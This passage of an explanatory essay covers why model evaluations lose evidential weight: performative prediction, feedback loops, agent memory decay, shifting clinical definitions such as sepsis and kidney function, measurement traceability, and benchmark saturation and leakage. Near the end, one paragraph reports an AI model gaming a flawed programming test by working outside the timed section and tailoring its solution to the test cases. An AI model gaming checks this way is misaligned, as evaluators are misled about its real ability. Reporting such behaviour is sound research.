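Twenty more patients die, and the model's AUC rises because the two groups have become easier to tell apart. Retraining would not reveal the harm either. The new model would predict a 20 per cent chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which is accurate as long as the hospital refuses to treat them.

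Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases can arise without unusual assumptions about the treatment, and in their simulations the AUC of a harmful model sometimes rose by more than 0.1. A helpful model's AUC can also fall, because when doctors successfully treat high-risk patients, those patients become more like everyone else. The proofs cover a simple setting in which the model has one yes-or-no input and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

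In that setting, they also prove that a model calibrated before deployment can stay calibrated afterwards only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. Stable calibration may therefore be a bad sign for a model that is supposed to prevent the outcome it predicts.

They recommend a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Such a trial measures whether using the model helps, which can't be determined from the model's accuracy alone, but it is expensive and may not be feasible. Another option is to build a model that predicts each patient's outcome both with and without treatment. Such a model could show that radiotherapy helps patients with fast-growing tumours most, but building it requires large trials or unusually complete records.

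### When does repeated retraining settle down?

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a general theory of these feedback loops. It calls a prediction performative if the prediction influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predictions can also change the inputs. Applicants may open or close credit lines to get a better score, without becoming any more likely to repay.

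Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution of cases depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results when people act on that model's predictions. Retraining then means choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss ℓ on cases z produced under the current model:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

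ε < γ/β.

The three quantities come from the assumptions of the theorem:

- **ε (sensitivity)** limits how strongly the world responds to the model. If the parameters change by some distance, the distribution of cases moves by at most ε times that distance. (The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that cases have to move to turn one distribution into the other.)
- **β (joint smoothness)** limits how abruptly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the cases change.
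- **γ (strong convexity)** is the minimum curvature of the loss, which must be above zero so that there is one well-defined best model.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The condition makes this factor less than 1.

In the heart-attack example, let θ be the predicted risk and let the loss be the squared error, so β and γ are both 2 and the condition is ε < 1. Suppose doctors set the dose in proportion to the predicted risk, with the full dose at 30 per cent and half at 15 per cent, and the benefit is proportional to the dose. The actual risk is 0.30 − 0.5θ, so ε is 0.5. Successive predictions are 30, 15, 22.5 and 18.75 per cent, and they approach 20 per cent, with the gap halving each time.

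With a strict threshold at 20 per cent, the theorem doesn't apply. A tiny change in the prediction across the threshold moves the actual risk by 15 percentage points, so no finite ε is large enough. This is why the predictions in the original example never settled. Graded treatment would solve the problem, but many treatments, such as surgery, are all or nothing.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the condition is easier to meet if part of the distribution doesn't respond to the model. If that part is always at least a share α of the distribution, ε only has to be below γ/((1 − α)β). A randomised hold-out is one way to create such a part.

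The theorem has a narrow scope. Neural networks generally do not have a strongly convex loss, and the theorem assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution, which rules out all the outside changes in the previous section. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions doesn't hold. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still gives the same condition.

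A stable model isn't necessarily a good one either. In the graded example, the stable prediction of 20 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but giving everyone the full dose would lower the risk to 15 per cent. A model that always predicted 27.5 per cent would also have a lower expected squared error (0.149 instead of 0.160), because patients would get more treatment, which would make the event rarer and so easier to predict.

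Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the one with the lowest loss are close when ε is small enough. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples where retraining converges to the model with the highest loss. Even the lowest loss would not guarantee good care, since a hospital that left all its high-risk patients to die could predict their deaths very accurately.

### When outputs become inputs

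A model's errors can also feed back into its later predictions without anyone acting on them. To forecast admissions two weeks ahead, a hospital might predict tomorrow's number, treat it as data to predict the next day's, and so on. Suppose each day's forecast is *a* times the previous day's. An error of 10 patients on the first day becomes 10 × *a*^k after k more days. After ten more days, it has shrunk to about 3.5 if *a* is 0.9, but grown to about 26 if *a* is 1.1, as it might be in an epidemic. The hospital can limit the error by restarting from the real count each day. It could also avoid the feedback by training a separate model for each number of days ahead, but it would then have more models to maintain.

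Something similar can happen across generations of models. According to ACP Internist, an editorial published with the Mount Sinai study noted that large language models collapse when developers repeatedly train them on their own output. The risk depends largely on whether the output replaces the original data or is added to it.

Consider a very simple model that estimates average blood pressure from 100 readings with a standard deviation of 15. Its standard error is 1.5. It then generates 100 artificial readings around its estimate, with the same standard deviation, and the next model estimates the average from those. If each generation uses only the latest artificial readings, the sampling errors add up, and the standard error of the hundredth model is 1.5 × √100 = 15. If each generation keeps all earlier readings, including the real ones, the new batch makes up a smaller and smaller share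 of the data. The standard error is then

1.5 × √(1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/100²) ≈ 1.9,

and it would never exceed 2, however many generations followed.

Keeping the original data doesn't protect as well against a consistent bias. If every artificial batch is half a point too high, the hundredth estimate is about 50 points too high when each batch replaces the earlier data and about 2 points too high when each batch is added to it. Both biases keep growing. A language model is far more complicated than an average, but the example shows why discarding the original data is dangerous. The example also assumes that nobody checks the artificial data. Using a proof checker or a human reviewer to reject wrong outputs adds information that the model didn't have.

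Storage is usually a minor concern in keeping medical data. Privacy can be a bigger one because a hospital may have to remove patients' data from its models, as *MLHOps* notes.

### One hundred steps

AI agents carry out long tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that it gets 100 steps right is

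0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

If it noticed and repaired nine out of ten errors, the chance would be about 90 per cent.

Errors can be more clustered or more evenly spread than they would be if they were independent. Suppose an agent copies records in batches of 100 and misreads 1 per cent of them overall. If a faulty scanner causes all the errors by ruining every record in one batch out of 100, then 99 per cent of batches are perfect. But if every batch contains exactly one unreadable record, no batch is perfect. For a task of 100 steps, 99 per cent reliability per step is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0 to 99 per cent.

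The 37 per cent figure is exact if each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, given that all earlier steps were right. That chance may fall during a long task because the agent has more and more material to keep track of. If its error rate rose steadily from 1 to 3 per cent over the 100 steps, the chance of a perfect run would be about 13 per cent.

### Agents whose memory decays

An agent that works for months usually keeps a memory of earlier sessions, and this memory can get worse even if the underlying language model stays the same. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AgingBench, to measure this. They generated long histories of conversations between a user and an assistant and planted facts in them, such as the user's favourite brands. In the main experiments, the histories ran for 50 sessions, and the facts whose recall they tracked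 were all planted in the first eight. They asked about these facts at ten points between session 8 and session 50 and scored the answers by fixed rules. They tested ten memory systems, including a searchable archive of past conversations, a notebook that the model edits after each session, and a summary that it keeps rewriting.

The table gives results for an older model, GPT-4o mini, and a newer one, GPT-6 Luna. In the first row, the model has no separate memory system and rereads the whole history before each answer.

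| Memory | Facts missing by session 50 (4o mini / 6 Luna) | Correct answers at session 50 (4o mini / 6 Luna) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history | none / none | 8% / 94% |
| Searchable archive | none / none | 58% / 62% |
| Notebook | 76% / 9% | 19% / 87% |
| Latest session plus running summary | 88% / 97% | 7% / 2% |

Updating the summary is much like training a model on model output after discarding the original data. Each version is based on the last, so a lost fact returns only if the user mentions it again. The archive keeps everything, but accuracy with it still fell by 37 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50 with either model. As similar facts about other people piled up, the search failed more often to find the right one, and Zhu and colleagues found that the older model rarely answered "I don't know".

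One case shows how an early mistake can lead to later ones. In session 4, a user said she was loyal to a skincare brand, but GPT-4o mini recorded the brand in its notebook as her preferred store. By session 12, the only brand the notebook labelled as cosmetics was a neighbour's, and the agent named it as the user's favourite. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five, and the agent later named a college roommate's brand instead.

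Replacing the model can help or harm a memory that the model rewrites. When GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-4o mini at session 30, more facts survived in the notebook than if the old model had continued. But when Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5, the running summary lost an extra 64 per cent of its stored facts. Replacing the model hardly affected the searchable archives. A hospital that upgrades an agent should therefore test whether the new model preserves the old memory, as well as whether it performs better from a fresh start.

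When GPT-6 Luna reread everything, it did well on questions about single facts but less well on questions that depend on a whole series of changes. In longer tests of 200 sessions, it was asked how many values something had had. It was right 92 per cent of the time when there were six values, but only 6 per cent of the time when there were 30. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping such counts in a structured record that the agent updates as it goes, though this requires knowing in advance which questions will matter.

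The histories were artificial, and most of the questions asked directly for a name or a number. The agents were less accurate when Zhu and colleagues asked them to perform tasks that relied on a remembered fact, such as drafting an email to the user's gym. They have not yet tested whether agents in real use decay at the same rate.

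## What happens when the outcome is redefined or measured differently?

A validation result can become weaker evidence of a model's accuracy even if the model, its outputs and the patients stay the same. When specialists replace the reference standard used to label patients, some patients are reclassified as having the disease and others as not having it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease under the old definition. A model flags 200 patients, 80 of them correctly. A new definition removes 30 of the old cases and adds 40 new ones. The model had flagged 28 of the removed cases and 10 of the added ones.

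| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 110 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 80 − 28 + 10 = 62 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 20 − 2 + 30 = 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 56% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 40% | 31% |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 81% |

The label changed for only 70 patients in 1,000, but the number of missed cases more than doubled because most of the new cases are of a kind the model was not trained to detect.

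To work out the model's new sensitivity, a hospital has to know which patients were relabelled as well as how many. Suppose it knew only that 30 patients no longer counted as cases and 40 others now did. The new sensitivity could be as low as 45 per cent if the model had flagged all 30 patients who were removed and none of the 40 who were added. It could be as high as 100 per cent if those removed included all 20 cases the model had missed, and the model had flagged everyone who was added.

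### Did the model get worse?

One reading of the table is that the model got worse. The other is that the old result was about a different target.

The first reading is literally false, since the model gave the same outputs for the same people, but a prediction process includes the task people use it for. If the hospital now relies on the alarms to find patients who meet the new definition, its process is less reliable for that task than the old process was for the old task. The model did catch 80 per cent of the patients who met the old definition, but that figure is now weaker evidence of how well it catches the patients the hospital wants to find.

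The choice between the readings matters most for past decisions. Suppose the new definition is a better way to detect the same condition, such as a blood test that picks up small heart attacks the old test missed. The 30 new cases that the model didn't flag were ill all along, and the hospital has reason to call them back. It should also review the 28 flagged patients who have lost the diagnosis, since some may have been treated for a condition they never had. If the new definition instead draws the boundary differently for another purpose, such as counting cases the same way in every hospital, the old decisions served a different purpose and the hospital doesn't need to recall anyone.

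On either reading, Durán's anti-defeat clause suggests that doctors may have been justified in trusting the old result until a better one was available.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction of the body to infection, and *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* notes that no test can confirm it. Specialists therefore define it by rules. A 1991 conference required a presumed infection and at least two of four signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat. A second conference extended the criteria in 2001. The 2016 definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected or proven infection and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ failure. *Early Detection of Sepsis With Machine Learning Techniques* explains that the signs used before Sepsis-3 were sensitive but also occurred in many patients without an infection.

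Other definitions of sepsis remain in use alongside Sepsis-3. In the United States, researchers mostly use Sepsis-3. Hospitals report the quality of their care under a definition called SEP-1, which keeps the older signs. Public health officials count cases with the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which is based on organ failure and sustained antibiotic treatment.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one model against all three definitions in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The model is version 2 of a sepsis alarm from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. The alarm's two versions may together be the most widely used machine learning model in health care. The researchers trained version 2 on Sepsis-3 labels from 2023, then ran it silently on 198,494 hospital visits in 2024.

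| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

(The last two rows are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.)

An evaluator could accurately report an AUC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same outputs, depending on how the outcome was defined. The model did not rank patients best under the definition it was trained on. Patients who met SEP-1 were the most likely to die in hospital, at 21.9 per cent, so they may have been easier to pick out. Changing the definition moved the AUC by up to 0.09, whereas Dutta and colleagues detected no week-to-week drift in it over five and a half months.

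The definition under which the model performs best also depends on the measure. The model scored highest under Sepsis-3 on precision-recall area, which averages the share of correct alarms over all levels of sensitivity. But a model that guessed would score about the share of visits with sepsis, which is higher under Sepsis-3. The model scored about 13 times as high as guessing under SEP-1, 8 times as high under Sepsis-3 and 6 times as high under ASE.

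The definitions also depend on what doctors do. In this study, the Sepsis-3 onset time was when staff took a blood culture or gave antibiotics. A hospital that began to order cultures sooner would record sepsis as starting earlier, so the same alarm would seem to give less warning.

Studies that use different labels are hard to compare. For version 1 of the alarm, Dutta and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.63 under a definition based on SEP-1 and 0.83 under a definition based on diagnosis codes. The two studies also had different patients, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone.

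The Sepsis-3 definition does not specify whether sepsis begins at the organ failure, at the first suspicion of infection, or at whichever comes earlier. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, trained three types of model on intensive-care records under each interpretation. The weakest model under the easiest interpretation had an AUC of 0.844, and the strongest model under the hardest had 0.829, so a reader who compared these results from separate papers would pick the weaker model.

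Part of that difference arose because each interpretation excluded different patients. Cohen and colleagues left out anyone whose sepsis, under the interpretation being tested, began within four hours of admission to intensive care. When they applied the strictest exclusions to every interpretation, the neural network's gap between the easiest and hardest interpretations fell from 0.063 to 0.012. For the strongest model, a gradient-boosted set of decision trees, the gap fell from 0.040 to 0.022. A new definition can therefore change which patients are included in the evaluation as well as which ones count as ill.

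### Kidney function with and without race

Laboratories usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The equation they used from 2009 gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. In July 2020, two American kidney organisations set up a task force to reconsider the use of race. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a 2021 equation that had been refitted without race.

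This changes the outcome that a kidney disease model predicts, because doctors commonly diagnose moderate or worse disease when the estimate is below 60. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculates that deleting the race term alone would raise the share of Black adults with this label from 5.8 to 10.4 per cent. A model calibrated to the old labels would predict little more than half the cases among them. The 2021 equation also adjusted its other terms, so its effect is different. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* reports that it lowers the number of US adults with kidney disease from 29.6 to 26.9 million. A hospital that responded by lowering every patient's predicted risk by the same factor would lower the predictions for Black patients, which should rise.

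Other models use the estimate of kidney function only as an input. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the two equations in 21,617 residents of Amsterdam and found that a heart-risk score gave virtually identical results with either. The study was cross-sectional, so it could not compare the predictions with later heart attacks.

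Créon, Magnani and colleagues (2026), in *Similar predictive performance and clinical utility of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation*, had outcome data for 27,125 patients in Stockholm. They replaced the 2009 equation for estimating kidney function with a newer European one, a separate change from the removal of race. The model predicts dialysis or a transplant, which a national register records regardless of the equation a laboratory uses. Its AUC stayed between 0.95 and 0.97. Calibration hardly changed with creatinine, but it improved with cystatin C, another blood marker, where the two-year calibration intercept went from −0.40 to 0.00. Because the outcome stayed the same, the researchers could attribute the improvement to the new input. When the outcome changes, a higher score may only mean that the new outcome is easier to predict.

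### Traceability in the laboratory

A definition can keep the same wording while the measurement behind it changes. If "abnormal" means a blood result above some limit, the label depends on the machine that produced the result.

Laboratories control this through metrological traceability. Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, define it as a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations that links a result to a reference. The chain starts with a reference method or a certified reference material, which is a sample whose content is known very accurately. The manufacturer checks its own measuring procedure against this reference, then uses that procedure to assign values to the calibrators it sells. The hospital sets its analyser with those calibrators. Each step adds uncertainty. If three steps have independent uncertainties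 of 1, 2 and 3 per cent, the result has an uncertainty of about √(1² + 2² + 3²) ≈ 3.7 per cent.

Where such a chain exists, results from different analysers are comparable, and laboratories call them standardised. Many substances have no complete reference system, so laboratories can only harmonise their results, for instance by agreeing on common procedures. Li and Plebani warn that a model trained on one method may perform worse on another, even if the test's name and unit are the same. An AUC therefore describes a model used with a particular measurement system, including its analyser, reagents and calibrators. A laboratory may change any of these without telling the people who run the model.

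Suppose a reading above 50 counts as abnormal, and a new batch of calibrators makes an analyser read 10 per cent high. Patients whose readings would have been between about 45.5 and 50 now get the diagnosis. If a model also uses the reading as an input, and each unit adds 0.1 to the log-odds, a rise from 50 to 55 increases a patient's predicted risk from 10 per cent to about 15. Because the inputs and the labels have both shifted upwards, the model's measured accuracy may barely change even though healthy people are being diagnosed.

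A decline in performance is easier to see when only the inputs change. *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models* (2020) examined nine clinical examples in which the method of measuring an input changed. The c-statistic shifted by up to 0.08 in either direction. Calibration intercepts ranged from −0.70 to 1.43, and slopes from 0.50 to 1.67. With a slope of 1, an intercept of 1.43 means that the true odds are about four times the predicted odds.

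Manufacturers' tests for troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood, are not standardised against each other. *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* reports that CoDE-ACS, a model for diagnosing heart attacks, was developed with one manufacturer's test and will need retraining and validation for others. The model in *Personalized diagnosis in suspected myocardial infarction* was instead built with six different tests, and its AUC in later cohorts was between 0.92 and 0.98 when it had repeated troponin readings.

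Champetier, Lopez-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for diagnosing non-ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction*, built their model using readings from a test made by Roche, then replaced them with readings from a test made by Abbott. Separately, they had cardiologists redo the diagnoses using different troponin limits for men and women. The model's performance held up in both cases.

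This is encouraging, but the comparison with the Abbott test used only patients from the studies that supplied the training data. The model and the cardiologists also relied partly on the same troponin readings, and Champetier and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the weight of troponin in the model. The labels themselves were somewhat uncertain, since the agreement rate for the diagnosis was 82.2 per cent in the larger of the two studies.

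Li and Plebani add that even a careful expert panel's diagnosis is not a reference material, because no chain of calibrations connects it to anything more fundamental. They propose keeping a file for each model that records the test, unit, measuring procedure, analyser and calibration status behind its data, and whether the results were standardised or only harmonised. Much existing data lacks the details such a file would need. *Cardiac troponin T and 28-day mortality in traumatic brain injury* notes that MIMIC, a widely used collection of American intensive-care records, does not uniformly specify which troponin test produced a result.

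### Labelling old cases twice

In a bridging study, researchers label the same archived cases by both the old and new standards and compare the model's outputs with each set of labels. This produces the counts in the table at the start of this section. Because the patients and outputs are the same in both columns, any difference must come from the labels.

This problem is older than medical AI. Pathologists grade prostate cancer with the Gleason score, which is higher for more aggressive-looking tumours. The urologist Peter Albertsen suspected that they had become stricter, so he had tissue from 1,858 men diagnosed between 1990 and 1992 graded again by someone who did not know the original scores. UConn Health Center reported that about 55 per cent of the samples got a higher score. Among men with the same score, mortality appeared 28 per cent lower with the new scores than with the original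 ones, although no one had lived any longer. Albertsen told Urology Times in *Decade long Gleason shift may influence study conclusions* that anyone who wants to compare new patients with old ones should have the old slides read again, because the grading standard has changed.

Suppose 10 of 100 men with low-grade tumours die, and 40 of 100 men with high-grade tumours. A stricter pathologist then moves 20 men from the low grade to the high grade, including 4 of the 10 who die. Mortality falls from 10 to 7.5 per cent in the low grade and from 40 to about 37 per cent in the high grade, although the total number of deaths is still 50. A model that had learned the old rates would now predict 56 deaths.

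If a model's task is to assign the grade itself, a change in the grading system changes the model's labels. A new version of the Gleason system for grading prostate cancer appeared in 2014. In *Race, tumor location, and disease progression among low‐risk prostate cancer patients*, a pathologist used it to regrade tumours that surgeons had removed earlier, and 200 patients, or 36 per cent, moved from a score of 6 to a higher score. A model that had reproduced the original grades perfectly would be wrong about all 200 under the new system.

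Some of those 200 may have moved because a different person was looking. Isolating the effect of the standard requires the same readers to apply both versions. *ISUP Grade Group Migration Between Prostate Biopsy and Radical Prostatectomy* describes 9,703 operations at four European centres that reported grades under both systems at once. Doctors use a biopsy to predict the grade of the whole tumour, and the redefinition made the same biopsies look like better predictors. The share of cases in which the biopsy grade was significantly too mild fell from 24.0 per cent under the older system to 19.5 per cent under the 2014 system, and specificity rose from 83 to 91 per cent.

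A bridging study needs a fair number of cases. In the example at the start, a random sample of 200 patients would contain only about 22 who met the new definition, so if the estimated sensitivity were 56 per cent, the true value could be anywhere from roughly 35 to 75 per cent. Relabelling only the 200 flagged patients would show what share of alarms were correct, but it would miss the 30 new cases that the model never flagged, so it could not be used to estimate sensitivity.

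Archives also reflect the standard in force when staff created them. If staff didn't suspect an infection, they didn't take a blood culture, and the record cannot show whether that patient would have met a definition that requires one. Stored tissue can be examined again under a new definition, but it is too late to test the patient for an infection they may have had years ago.

### When the new standard is disputed

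A bridging study measures how much the choice of standard matters, but it does not determine which standard is right. People still disagree about the right standard for kidney function.

*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* argues against the 2021 equation. It cites a Paris study in which the old equation was almost unbiased for Black and white patients, while the new one overestimated kidney function in white patients by about 3 units and underestimated it in Black patients by about 5. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports mixed evidence from the US. One team found that the equation refitted without race assigned patients to the right stage of disease about as often as before, with modest bias. Another found that leaving race out made the estimates less accurate. Both teams thought cystatin C could give accurate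 estimates without race.

Researchers can measure kidney function directly in some patients and compare both equations with the result. But the task force considered the consequences for care as well as accuracy, and those consequences can be large. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, the estimated median time for Black patients to reach the threshold for a transplant was 13.9 years with the old equation's race term and 12.0 years without it. Removing the term corrects a delay of almost two years for some patients if the old equation was wrong about them. Otherwise, the earlier date has to be justified on grounds other than accuracy.

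When an outcome can't be measured directly, researchers can ask which definition better identifies the people who come to harm. Lai, Syngelaki and Nicolaides (2021), in *Impact of new definitions of preeclampsia at term*, compared definitions of pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. The traditional definition covered 40.6 per cent of the women who developed severe high blood pressure, and the broadest new one covered 66.9 per cent. Any definition that adds cases and removes none will cover at least as many of these women, so higher coverage alone doesn't make the broad definition better. Researchers also have to count the women it labels who come to no harm.

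Sometimes the outcome has no agreed definition to begin with. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, find no consensus on what "normal" means for systems that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. The definition could exclude every chronic change, or allow the stable changes expected in an elderly patient with lung disease. They want professional bodies or regulators to settle the definition before hospitals use such systems, and manufacturers to disclose the one they used. Some of these systems detect over 99 per cent of abnormal X-rays, but a hospital that counts old scars as normal cannot assume that figure applies if the study counted them as abnormal.

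For sepsis, the sensible choice of definition depends on what the alarm is for. A hospital that wants to improve its SEP-1 quality reports needs the SEP-1 figures, even if its doctors prefer Sepsis-3 at the bedside. A hospital that wants to treat patients earlier needs to know which definition best identifies those who benefit from early antibiotics, and none of the three was designed for that purpose. The ASE figures may also need replacing soon, because Dutta and colleagues report that a revised version is under consideration.

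## Why do tests and other indicators stop being good evidence?

When the definition of sepsis changes, an old test result no longer measures how well a model predicts sepsis as it is now defined. Even if the definition stays the same, a test result can become weaker evidence that a model is reliable if it becomes easier for an unreliable model to achieve the same result.

Take a hospital that calls a model reliable if its true accuracy meets some minimum, and a test that models either pass or fail. The weight of a pass is

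weight = P(pass | reliable) / P(pass | unreliable),

or how many times likelier a reliable model is to pass than an unreliable one. By Bayes' theorem, the hospital should multiply its earlier odds that the model is reliable by this number. The table starts from even odds. Between the two rows, developers have found methods that raise scores on the test without making models much better at the job.

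| | Reliable models that pass | Unreliable models that pass | Weight of a pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| Same test later | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% | 20% |

The hospital now learns almost nothing from a pass. A fail is still informative because an unreliable model is four times as likely to fail as a reliable one. The test may therefore be worth keeping to reject bad models.

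Whether an old pass is still good evidence depends on what went wrong with the test. If new methods made the test easy, a model built before those methods existed could not have benefited from them, so its pass still has a weight of 9. But if researchers discover that unreliable models could pass it all along, every past result is weaker evidence than people thought. The accuracy of Wu and Zhang's criminality classifier is an example of the second case, because its two sources of photographs differed from the start.

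### Scores near the ceiling

A test separates two models best when both get a substantial share of the questions wrong. An improvement that raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 would take a model from 50 per cent correct to 73 per cent, a gap of about 3.4 standard errors on 100 questions. The same improvement would take a model from 95 per cent correct to 98 per cent, a gap of only 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

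In 2026, people compared the hacking abilities of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to the research group Epoch AI, the models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used for the comparison, so those benchmarks could hide a large difference between them. Newer and harder benchmarks showed that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Some of the people who thought the models were about equal had seen results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and they were right about that version.

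Better AI can also make an indicator misleading if the indicator compares a system with something else. Ferrario and colleagues treat complementarity, in which a person and an AI together make fewer errors than either alone, as one sign of a reliable process. A doctor who is right 85 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time achieve complementarity if together they are right 90 per cent of the time. If the hospital then buys an AI that is right 97 per cent of the time and the pair reaches 96 per cent, the pair has become more reliable but has lost complementarity, because the AI alone makes fewer errors. Ferrario and colleagues also note that a very inaccurate team can achieve complementarity if its members are even worse on their own.

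### Humanity's Last Exam

Scores on a new test can rise quickly, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created the exam because leading language models had scored above 90 per cent on MMLU, an older exam covering many subjects. The questions range from category theory to hummingbird anatomy, and each has a short answer that a computer can mark.

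When the paper appeared in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8.0 per cent, by OpenAI's o1. The low score was partly by design. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts to write questions, and only the roughly 13,000 that stumped a panel of existing models went on to human review. Models on that panel, including o1, were bound to score badly. But the filter can't fully explain the low scores, because Grok 2 was not on the panel and scored only 3.0 per cent.

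Scores this low carried little information. Phan and colleagues warned that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress, because a model can sometimes guess an answer. The exam therefore became more informative as models improved. *ReThinker* (2026) reports a score of about 25.4 per cent for Grok-4 on the text-only questions, and *Watson & Holmes* (February 2026) reports a top score of about 38 per cent on the public leaderboard.

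The Grok-4 score excludes questions with images, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is too large for this omission to explain. Phan and colleagues had thought models could plausibly pass 50 per cent by the end of 2025.

A model that answered every question on the exam correctly would probably score below 100 per cent, because some of the official answers may be wrong. In July 2025, researchers at the science laboratory FutureHouse argued that about 30 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues had several experts review a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, let the question writers reply, and found disagreement on about 18 per cent. Counting every question that even one reviewer disputed would have raised this to 25 per cent. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4 per cent for the whole public set. If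 all those disputed answers were wrong, someone who knew every right answer would score about 85 per cent, and a model could score higher only by matching wrong answers in the key.

The test's makers kept a private set of questions and promised a rolling version, with corrections and new questions, for when models approached the maximum score. Correcting doubtful answers makes a high score more informative, but only harder questions would leave room for stronger models to score higher.

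How strongly a test result supports a claim depends on the claim. Phan and colleagues say that high accuracy on their benchmark would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not alone suggest that a model can do research independently. It would be even less useful to a hospital choosing a sepsis alarm.

### Leaked questions and repeated attempts

Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the data that developers use to train the next model. If a model could solve 60 per cent of the questions unaided but has memorised the answers to 30 per cent of them, it scores

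0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 60% = 72%.

The model would score 60 per cent on fresh questions of the same difficulty, which is why a private set is useful. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared models' scores on a popular public set with their scores on more than a thousand new problems written to match it. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of having memorised the old ones. A leak therefore makes some models' scores weaker evidence than others', and subtracting the same number from every score can't correct for it.

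Developers can also use up a test without seeing a single answer, by trying many models and reporting the best. Say a hospital demands 85 per cent on 200 test cases, and a developer has 20 versions of a model that are each truly right 80 per cent of the time. One version has about a 4 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the luck of each version is independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 59 per cent. A model whose true accuracy is 90 per cent would pass 99 per cent of the time on a single attempt. The weight of a pass is about 23 when each developer makes one attempt, and 1.7 when everyone submits the best of 20. (Versions tested on the same cases tend to share their luck, so the real loss would be smaller.)

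Durán makes a related point about the settings that developers choose before training, such as the number of layers in a neural network. He cites an experiment by van Rijn and Hutter in which a model's performance varied with how different researchers chose and tuned these settings. Durán argues that people can manufacture high accuracy fairly easily unless some outside standard governs the choice.

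An AI agent can now find the weak points of a test by itself. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a programming task with known scoring flaws. The model did an unusual amount of its work outside the timed part of the program and tailored its solution to the test cases. A high score on that task is weak evidence that the program would be fast on anything else.

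### Detectors of AI-written text

Teachers and editors use detectors to judge whether a person wrote a text. A detector depends on differences between human and machine writing, and better generators leave fewer of them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, reports results for a simple detector tested on text from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The detector, which used the frequencies of words and word pairs, was right about 88 per cent of the time for text from the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and 74 per cent for text from the largest, with 1.5 billion. If both kinds of error were equally common, the detector was about 7 times as likely to label a text "machine" when the smallest version wrote it as when a person did, but less than 3 times as likely when the largest version wrote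 it.

A second detector, made by further training a language model, recovered much of the loss and caught about 95 per cent of the text from the largest version. The decline was therefore partly due to the detection method.

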